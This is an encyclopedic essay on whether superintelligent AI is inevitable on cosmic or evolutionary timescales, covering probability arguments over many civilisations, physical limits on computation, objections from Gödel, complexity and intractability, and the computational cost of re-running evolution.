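# Whether Advanced Artificial Intelligence Is Inevitable on Cosmic or Evolutionary Timescales

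## The claim and the steps it depends on

According to the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is inevitable on cosmic or evolutionary timescales, some intelligence will build machines far more capable than humans, given enough time and enough separate attempts, even if the humans alive now never do. The builder might be a later human society, a descendant of humans, another species that evolves on Earth, or an alien civilisation. Most AI forecasts extrapolate a trend in computing or research to arrive at a date, but this claim gives no date. It depends on there being many chances, so it could still be true if one civilisation failed to build such a machine or decided against it.

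Human-level AI is a machine that matches human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Superintelligence, the "advanced AI" of the claim, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which leaves open whether the machine is conscious. A machine exactly at the human level is a slightly artificial idea because software already beats people in many fields, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) remark in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. But the two levels still need separate arguments, because someone could accept that machines will match humans and doubt that they will ever go far past them.

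Philosophers study the question for what it implies about minds and about reasoning from evolution. Astrobiologists want to know what to search for. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) presents a statistical model in which a cosmos dominated by detectable AI is more likely than one dominated by detectable biological intelligence. AI researchers are interested because the evolution of the human brain is one of the few sources of evidence outside their field about how hard it is to build advanced AI.

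### Four separate claims

People who call superintelligence inevitable may have any of four things in mind.

- The human claim: humans will build superintelligence.
- The Earth claim: some intelligence that originates on Earth will eventually build it.
- The cosmic claim: some intelligence somewhere will build it.
- The every-civilisation claim: every technological civilisation that lasts long enough will build it.

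The human claim entails the Earth claim, which entails the cosmic claim, but neither converse holds. If humanity died out next century without building superintelligence, the human claim would be false, but the other three would still be open.

The every-civilisation claim applies only to civilisations that last long enough, so it does not imply the other claims on its own. The cosmic claim follows if at least one civilisation lasts that long, and the human claim follows if human civilisation does. If every technological species destroys itself early, the every-civilisation claim is still true, but only because no civilisation meets its condition. The human claim does not imply the every-civilisation claim, because one civilisation building superintelligence does not prove that all of them would. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*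 (2024) comes close to that inference. It treats superintelligence as a danger to technical civilisations in general, and it opens with the speed of AI progress on Earth, which is a single case.

Denials of the claim need the same care. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that humans will probably not build superintelligence, and that too few species anywhere will build it for such machines to dominate the conscious life of the universe. This conclusion is about as pessimistic as any in this literature, but it still allows a handful of species across all of space and time to build superintelligence, which would be enough for the cosmic claim.

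### Inevitable, possible and soon

For these claims, an event is inevitable if its probability is close to one under stated conditions. Chalmers's condition is that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He does not define a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) takes the argument to show that superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable, since natural disasters or a lack of motivation could prevent it. That is a fair reading of the claim about humans, because a single disaster could stop them from ever building superintelligence.

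"Inevitable" can also mean unavoidable, a sense that Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), a blog essay, takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An outcome can be nearly certain without being unavoidable in this sense. For example, every civilisation might be free not to build superintelligence, but there might be so many civilisations that one of them is nearly certain to build it. Only the probability matters for the cosmic claim, since nobody can abstain on behalf of the whole universe.

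Some writers claim that advanced AI is certain, not just highly probable. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this strong version to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 declared a machine-driven break in history certain, and to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who calls it humanity's "destiny". They contrast both with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose version depends on technological development continuing and superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions are likely but neither is guaranteed. Fisher and Severini object that the strong version rests on a philosophy of history that treats exponential growth in computer hardware as representative of technology as a whole. The objection seems right, but it does not apply to an argument from many attempts, which does not depend on exponential growth.

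"Possible" is a far weaker claim than "inevitable", and an outcome that is only possible at one stage of history can become inevitable at the next. *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (2016) sorts imaginable universes by this distinction. In one type, life is only possible, but intelligence is inevitable once life has appeared. In another, life is inevitable, but intelligence is only possible. Nobody knows which type our universe is.

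Whether advanced AI will arrive soon is a separate question from whether it is inevitable. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that the curve of technological progress would turn vertical by 2025 at the latest. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" by 2000. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once estimated that runaway growth in machine intelligence would come in 2021, but he later dropped that estimate. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), a paper on the search for alien civilisations, suggests that human-level AI may arrive before the end of this decade. A missed date is evidence against the method used to predict it, but hardly evidence about what will happen in the next million years.

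A distant outcome can be easier to predict than a near one. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict an hour into her journey, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. He grants that if human history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, later, or not at all. But he expects that if development continues, most important capabilities that some technology could provide will eventually become available, and he states this view more precisely as his technological completion conjecture.

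The claim concerns timescales of billions of years or more. On the dates Bostrom gives, Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and the oldest undisputed fossils are 3.5 billion years old. Cells with a nucleus took some 1.8 billion years to evolve from simpler ones, and the first multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion. The earliest human-like ancestors lived about 2 million years ago and the first farmers 10,000 years ago. A star like the Sun shines for roughly 10 billion years and the smallest stars for trillions, while the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. *In the search for alien life*, a Space.com article, notes that if superintelligence arrives as early as its more enthusiastic forecasters expect, it will come about 250 years after the Industrial Revolution. A delay of a million years would make every dated forecast wrong, but it would amount to less than a four-thousandth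 of Earth's age.

### The chain of steps

For superintelligence to appear at a given site, such as a planet, five things have to hold.

1. Superintelligence is possible: physics and mathematics permit it.
2. A technological species arises, meaning a species that accumulates technology across generations and could reach electronics and computing.
3. The species survives long enough to do the work.
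4. It tries.
5. It is able to succeed.

Superintelligence is possible if some arrangement of matter would be superintelligent, but a species might still be unable to find that arrangement. Bostrom allows that a technology could be consistent with every physical law yet too difficult to develop, even with an indefinitely long effort.

The survival step requires a species to last only until it builds superintelligence, because the cosmic claim is about whether this ever happens. A species that built it two billion years ago and then vanished would make the claim true. The Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many civilisations humans might contact, depends heavily on the average lifetime of a civilisation, because two civilisations have to overlap in time to exchange signals. Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*,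 drop the lifetime by counting the technological species that have ever existed, so their count, like the cosmic claim, includes species that have died out.

The claim also depends on civilisations trying to build advanced AI. The *Philosophical Disquisitions* essay says that people will probably create a technology if it is feasible, brings a strategic advantage and comes with incentives to build it. This generalises from human behaviour, and aliens may have different motives.

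Suppose superintelligence is possible. Write p for the chance that a given site produces it. Then

p = P(arises) × P(survives, if it arises) × P(tries, if it survives) × P(able, if it tries).

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them is exact even if the steps are related. If survival, trying and ability each have a chance of one in ten, together they cut p by a factor of a thousand, which is little on a cosmic scale. The first factor could be smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude. Frank and Sullivan split it into the chances that life appears, that life leads to intelligence and that intelligence leads to technology. They treat the product as unknown because no theory predicts it and Earth is the only known case.

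Whether superintelligence is possible is not a factor in the product because the answer is the same at every site. If physics rules superintelligence out, p is zero everywhere. Any other obstacle shared by all attempts would likewise make them all fail.

### What a large number of attempts can do

Take N sites, each with the same chance p, and suppose that what happens at one has no effect on the others. A single site fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

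1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np).

The approximation holds when p is small, and the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of successes. For illustration, let N be 10^20, well below Frank and Sullivan's count of planets at a habitable distance from their stars.

| Chance per site, p | Expected successes, Np | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-19 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10^-20 | 1 | 63% |
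| 10^-21 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10^-23 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

At least one success is all but certain if p, the chance of success at each site, is one in ten billion billion, but unlikely if p is a hundred times smaller. No one could tell those two values apart by intuition. For a 99% chance of at least one success, Np, the number of sites multiplied by p, has to reach about 4.6, whatever N is.

Even a vast number of sites, N, does not show that success is likely unless there is a lower bound on p, the chance of success at each site. The popular argument that anything with a non-zero chance must happen given enough tries is mathematically sound, since some N is large enough for any fixed p above zero. But the number of sites available may be smaller than that. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case they call Hard Intelligence, in which evolution reaches human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets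 with life. On 10^20 such planets, the expected number of successes would be 10^-980.

A best guess at p cannot replace a bound either. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show why with a toy calculation about alien life. They multiply nine unknown factors to get the chance of intelligent life at each star, and they suppose that each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars then has 100 expected civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. When they instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. The average chance per star is one in a billion in both calculations, but some random draws make the chance so small that the galaxy is probably empty. Draws that give a high chance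 cannot offset these, because the probability of at least one civilisation cannot exceed 1, however many are expected.

Large numbers also affect the four claims differently. The human claim rests on one attempt, or a few if civilisation can collapse and recover. The Earth claim rests on however many technological species the planet can still produce, which is far fewer than 10^20. Only the cosmic claim benefits from the total number of planets. The every-civilisation claim becomes less likely as the number of civilisations grows. If each long-lived civilisation had a 99% chance of building superintelligence, independently of the rest, the chance that all of 1,000 such civilisations did so would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Sandberg and colleagues raise a similar objection to the idea that all alien civilisations hide or destroy themselves, because whatever makes them do so would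 have to work almost without exception.

An observation selection effect makes it hard to take the missing lower bound from Earth, where a technological species did arise. This bias occurs because observers can exist only where the conditions for observers were met. Plus Magazine explains selection effects with the example of someone who nets a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks smaller fish if smaller fish slip through the mesh. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom note that every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. Philosophers dispute how much observers may infer from the fact that they exist, so Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that remains informative despite the effect, such as the timing of the major steps in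 Earth's history and the traits that evolved more than once.

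## How much room physics and computation leave above the human level

Whether superintelligence is possible depends on universal limits, which physics, mathematics or the nature of a task sets for every possible mind. A species limit comes from the biology or history of one species, so another species or a machine might not share it. The best-known limits on the human brain are species limits.

### The brain's constraints

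The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less power than many laptops use. Its neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron can fire a few hundred spikes a second at most, and Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) puts the average between 0.1 and 1. Even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second. The skull limits the brain's size, and a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so much of the brain's growth happens after birth, during a childhood that lasts well over a decade. Each child also has to learn from the beginning, because nobody can copy one brain's knowledge into another.

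Machines don't share the brain's biological limits. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in a cable travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but a computer can fill a building. Machines do need long training, something like a childhood: AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. But engineers have to train a system only once and can then copy it in minutes. They can also redesign a machine from scratch, whereas evolution can only modify existing brains.

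### What physics allows

A machine still has to obey physics. One limit concerns the energy a computer needs to erase information. According to Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* sets out, erasing one bit takes an energy of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. The reason is that the laws of physics never destroy information. When a computer erases a bit, the information in it escapes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

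At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would therefore be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on two numbers. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses across the brain each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21. These figures assume the right software, which may be very hard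 to create.

Dividing 7 × 10^21 erasures by 10^15 FLOP does not show that a computer could do seven million times as much as the brain on the same power, because a FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, and on a standard computer those steps erase bits. Carlsmith explains this in his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He calculates that 20 watts would allow about 10^21 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, and only about 10^19 with the multiplier circuits in use today.

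A computer could also avoid most erasures, which are the only steps that Landauer's principle restricts. The operation AND loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0. NOT is reversible because its output determines its input. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible operations, which in principle need not release any heat.

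On the stricter figure of 10^19, a machine with the brain's power supply could still do 10,000 times the 10^15 FLOP per second that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But when he scales up artificial neural networks that predict the activity of cells in the retina, he gets up to 10^20 FLOP per second for the whole brain. If that were the true requirement, a 20-watt machine of this kind would fall short of the brain by a factor of ten, though its builder could make up the difference by giving it 200 watts.

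Another limit concerns speed. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asks how fast a computer with a mass of one kilogram could possibly run. A computer works by moving from one physical state to another that is distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds). It can therefore perform at most

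2E/πħ

operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains mc^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The design of the computer makes no difference. If the energy is spread over a thousand times as many components, each component runs a thousand times more slowly.

Nobody is likely to build such a machine. It would have to convert all its mass to energy, so Lloyd compares the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Just removing its errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives stricter bounds than Lloyd's, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computers and a billion for serial ones. Lloyd's more realistic design stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations a second.

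| System | Rate per second | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to match the brain, by Carlsmith's main estimate | 10^13 to 10^17 | FLOP |
| Fugaku, a supercomputer of 2020 | 4 × 10^17 | FLOP |
| Landauer's limit for 20 watts at 300 K | 7 × 10^21 | bit erasures |
| Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | logical operations |
| Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | logical operations |

The physical limit on computing speed for ordinary matter is so far above the brain's speed that it hardly matters whether we count in FLOP or logical operations. Even if matching the brain takes 10^21 FLOP per second and each FLOP takes a million logical operations, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could match ten trillion brains. He warns that there is no guarantee anyone will reach these limits, but a machine a billion times slower would still be far faster than a brain.

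### Whether more computation means more intelligence

A fast computer with a poor program only produces poor answers sooner. But if software already matched a human, more computing power would at least make it faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. That would be a great advantage in research or engineering, but it would not help with a problem that a human could not solve in any amount of time.

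To ask whether there is a maximum level of intelligence, one needs a definition that does not depend on humans. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter propose one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent, meaning anything that observes and acts, by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. An agent scores highly if it does well in a wide range of environments.

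No agent can score more than 1 on this measure, because neither the rewards nor the sum of the weights can exceed 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score any agent can reach. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score itself as only asymptotically computable, which means that a program can approach the true value but never finish calculating it.

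The measure therefore shows that intelligence can have a universal limit, but not how close humans are to it. It gives more weight to simpler environments. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Different weights might rank agents differently, but there would still be a maximum score.

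The no-free-lunch theorems seem to challenge the idea that one mind can be generally better than another. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists versions for learning and for optimisation, the search for the best option. In the learning version, every method does equally well on new cases, averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen ten binary digits and has to guess the next. Half of all possible sequences that begin with those ten digits continue with 0 and half with 1, so any rule for guessing is right half the time on average.

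But the average treats a world with laws as no more likely than one in which the past is no guide to the future. Real problems have structure, and a learner can do better by expecting that kind of structure. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the theorems allow for a good model of any particular computable function. The theorems also apply to brains as much as to machines, so if they ruled out superintelligence, they would also rule out humans being more intelligent than mice.

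Chaos sets a firmer limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error d in measuring the present grows exponentially, reaching about d × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. If errors double every day, making measurements a thousand times more precise extends a forecast by only ten days, and making them a million times more precise extends it by twenty. No intelligence, including an alien one, can remove this limit. But it affects only some tasks. For example, a superintelligence could design a building that withstands storms without being able to predict a storm a year ahead.

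Weather forecasting also illustrates the difference between a ceiling and diminishing returns. A ceiling is a level of performance that nothing can exceed, while diminishing returns mean that each further gain requires more resources than the last. In the simple model of exponential error growth, there is no fixed ceiling on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but every extra ten days requires another thousandfold gain in precision.

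A ceiling rules out superintelligence only if it lies near the human level in most domains. Humans have already reached the ceiling in noughts and crosses, where a careful player never loses. Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, but computers have shown that it is well above the best human players. Diminishing returns can make progress slow or expensive without ruling it out, so they matter more to a forecast of the next decade than to a claim about billions of years. Whether they would stop a machine that improves itself is a separate question.

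### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

Some philosophers and scientists think machines cannot reach the human level. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for this in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. They start from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving statements. If a formal system is consistent and can express simple arithmetic, it contains a true statement that it cannot prove.

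Lucas, quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), takes a machine to be a "concrete instantiation of a formal system". For any such machine, there is a statement that it cannot prove but that a human, according to Lucas, can see is true. Since this holds for every machine, he concludes that no human mind is a machine.

The weak step is the claim that the human can see that the statement is true. The human can see only that it is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To go further, the human would have to know that the system is consistent, which nobody could easily establish for a program complicated enough to match a brain. Alan Turing had another answer, which *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes. He wrote that the argument assumes a machine that never makes errors, but "this is not a requirement for intelligence". Human mathematicians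 make mistakes, so a machine that matches them may too.

According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose argues in his book *Shadows of the Mind* that the procedures mathematicians follow ought to be knowable, at least if mathematicians really are doing what they think they are doing. He has a second argument for people who think that mathematicians unknowingly follow an algorithm too complex to understand. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) reasons directly about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, without using Gödel's theorem. It concludes only that at least one human cannot be both computable and sound, where soundness is roughly freedom from error. Anyone who doubts that humans are sound can accept this and still think that they are computable.

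Gödel's theorem is true on every planet, so if the argument from it worked, it would limit alien builders who used ordinary computers, but not those who used something else. Penrose thinks that mathematical insight depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate. If he is right, an engineer might still build a device that uses the same processes. The argument also would not rule out an ordinary computer surpassing humans in science, strategy or engineering, unless those require the same insight.

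### Whether a mind is too complex to model

In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), the AI researcher Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith summarise the case they made in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that a computer can run only what someone can express as a mathematical model, and that nobody can model a complex system, such as the human mind and body, well enough to reproduce its behaviour. They conclude that machines can only partially emulate a human, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather.

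Complex systems, in the technical sense used here, evolve, depend on context, and never settle into a stable set of possible states. They are also non-ergodic, which means that averages over past behaviour do not reliably predict future behaviour. A program that learns from data about such a system would therefore learn from a sample that does not represent what comes next. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument and stresses that the obstacle is a lack of adequate models, so faster hardware would not help.

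The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that human-level AI requires a system with abilities in the human range rather than a copy of the brain, and that the system could work completely differently. It does not need a perfect model of the world, since humans constantly act on incomplete knowledge and manage reasonably well. Engineers also build things they cannot model exactly, such as steam engines.

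Rapaport also distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems (the "Epistemic Cannot") from the claim that no mathematics ever could (the "Logical Cannot"), which Landgrebe and Smith conflate. They assert the logical version and compare it to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they give no such proof, relying instead on the failure of existing methods and on the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come.

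A lack of known methods is a limit on present human mathematics, and an alien civilisation with a million more years of mathematics might not share it. Only the logical version of the argument would hold however advanced the builder, and that version is unsupported. Even then, it would apply only to builders who had to model a mind in order to make one, and evolution produced human minds without modelling anything.

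### Whether learning a mind is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, do offer a proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they do not deny that human-level AI is possible in principle. Their claim is that finding the right program takes an impossible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set that humans might show in situation s, the program A has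 to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. Ingenia does not even have to succeed every time, so long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The proof shows that anyone who could do this could also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must find out whether a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. A solver could run Ingenia's method on these examples several times and test the best resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning the work needed grows impractically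 fast as the problem gets larger. Ingenia's task must therefore be intractable too.

van Rooij and colleagues direct this conclusion at predictions of human-level AI "within the next few decades or so". If the proof were right, though, waiting longer might not help much. Suppose the search took 2^n steps. A one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit, running for the present age of the universe, would complete about 2 × 10^68 steps. That is enough for n = 227 but not for n = 228, and 228 binary digits are hardly enough to describe a situation in a human life.

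Guerzhoy finds the error in what the proof assumes about the data. Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from human behaviour, which is highly structured, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from any source that a computer could efficiently sample. That is a much harder task, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can do it. He then replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although machines have learned to do so. It would even show that a machine cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

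A problem can be intractable in general even if many particular cases of it are easy. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including those, such as the ones used in cryptography, whose results cannot be learned from examples. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can do this in their heads, and that any steps they write on paper could be included in the data. He claims only that nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is intractable.

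His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Ingenia's task also differs from achieving human-level AI, because a machine can match human performance without behaving like a human. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters with moves that no grandmaster would consider.

The proof uses no facts about human beings, so a sound version would also apply to aliens who tried to learn a mind from examples of its behaviour. But because it uses no such facts, it fails to show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Even if someone repaired the proof using details of human behaviour, the result might have little bearing on aliens, whose behaviour could be easier to learn or who might build minds by some other method.

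## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about engineering it

The best-known argument that building human-level AI is possible starts from the fact that evolution has already produced human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He argues that evolution, like engineering, works by trial and error with limited time and materials, so designing something as good as what has evolved is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compares intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and aeroplanes far surpassed these animals within a few decades of their invention.

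Moravec thought that AI researchers mainly lacked fast enough computers. He calculated that the human visual system did the work of 1.6 million PDP-10s, the standard computer in AI research at the time, and he expected new electronics to close a millionfold gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argued that the ideas of the time might not be adequate even with a billion times more processing power, and that existing computers might be enough with the right program. Supercomputers passed Moravec's target by the late 1990s without coming near human-level AI, so the doubt about ideas was justified.

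Chalmers reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, humans can do it too within centuries. Evolution had no foresight, but people can plan, so they ought to be much faster.

### What the argument proves

A human brain is a physical object, so at least one arrangement of matter has human-level intelligence. Evolution also shows that a process without foresight can produce such an arrangement from simple organisms. But evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than humans, so it gives no direct evidence that superintelligence is possible.

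Anyone who concludes that humans can build a machine with human-level intelligence has to assume that engineers can find a design that works, and anyone who concludes that they will do it soon also has to assume that the search will be short. The analogy with flight gives both assumptions some support, though it is only one example, and people choose it because it turned out well. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* presents an imagined sceptic about flying machines, who argues that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers may have to evolve their machines too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers succeeded without doing this, and without first working out how birds soar.

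In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman gives a more general reason for optimism. Evolution makes small random changes and keeps those that help an organism reproduce. Humans can use theory to plan designs whose parts are useless until assembled, which is how they achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Shulman therefore treats how hard something was for evolution to produce as an upper bound on how hard it is for humans. He adds that planning may be a larger advantage for some problems than for others, so the bound does not show how much easier intelligence will be to engineer.

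The bound also depends on how lucky evolution was. Chalmers strengthens his premises by specifying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and non-miraculously", and he expects people who think this took extraordinary luck to disagree. But a mechanical process can still depend on luck, as a lottery draw does, and one winner doesn't show that buying a ticket is a good way to get rich.

### Two versions of the argument

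Shulman and Bostrom add a premise about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. In the case they call Hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence.

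Their *argument from problem difficulty* has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so is non-hard for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level AI before long. Premise 3 requires some reason, from outside evolutionary history, to trust engineers with this kind of problem. But someone with enough confidence in engineers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and would not need the evolutionary argument. The argument is therefore most useful to people with moderate confidence in engineers.

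Their *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on computing power instead of ingenuity. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that tests a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats the process. The argument continues:

3. Before long, engineers will have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant work of natural selection on a human timescale.
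4. They will then be able to get results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

This version requires much less of the engineers, and its third step is a claim about computer speed that one can check.

### The cost of re-running evolution

Shulman and Bostrom count only the evolution of nervous systems, which began less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip most of what came before. Computers run on electricity, for instance, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain means running it while it develops and learns.

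About 10^19 insects are alive today. If each had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to account for all other animals, giving 10^25. Humans contribute almost nothing, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run all these neurons a billion times faster than life does. The speed it needs is

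10^25 × 10^9 × c,

where c is the number of FLOP per second it takes to simulate one neuron in real time. That depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Type of simulation | FLOP per second for each neuron (c) | FLOP per second for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 10^6 | 10^40 |
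| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, but their inputs produce a low end of 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every thousand seconds. Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, is roughly 100 to a million FLOP per second for each neuron, which would put the total between 10^36 and 10^40.

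The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), just enough to reach 10^31. In June 2026 the fastest machine listed by TOP500 (2026) was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. That is about 200 times the speed of the K computer, close to what growth at the old pace would have produced.

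The world's AI chips together are much faster than any supercomputer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts their cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100s. Each H100, an Nvidia chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the low precision typical of AI work, so the total is about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP per second. The lowest figure in the range is still some 700 million times higher.

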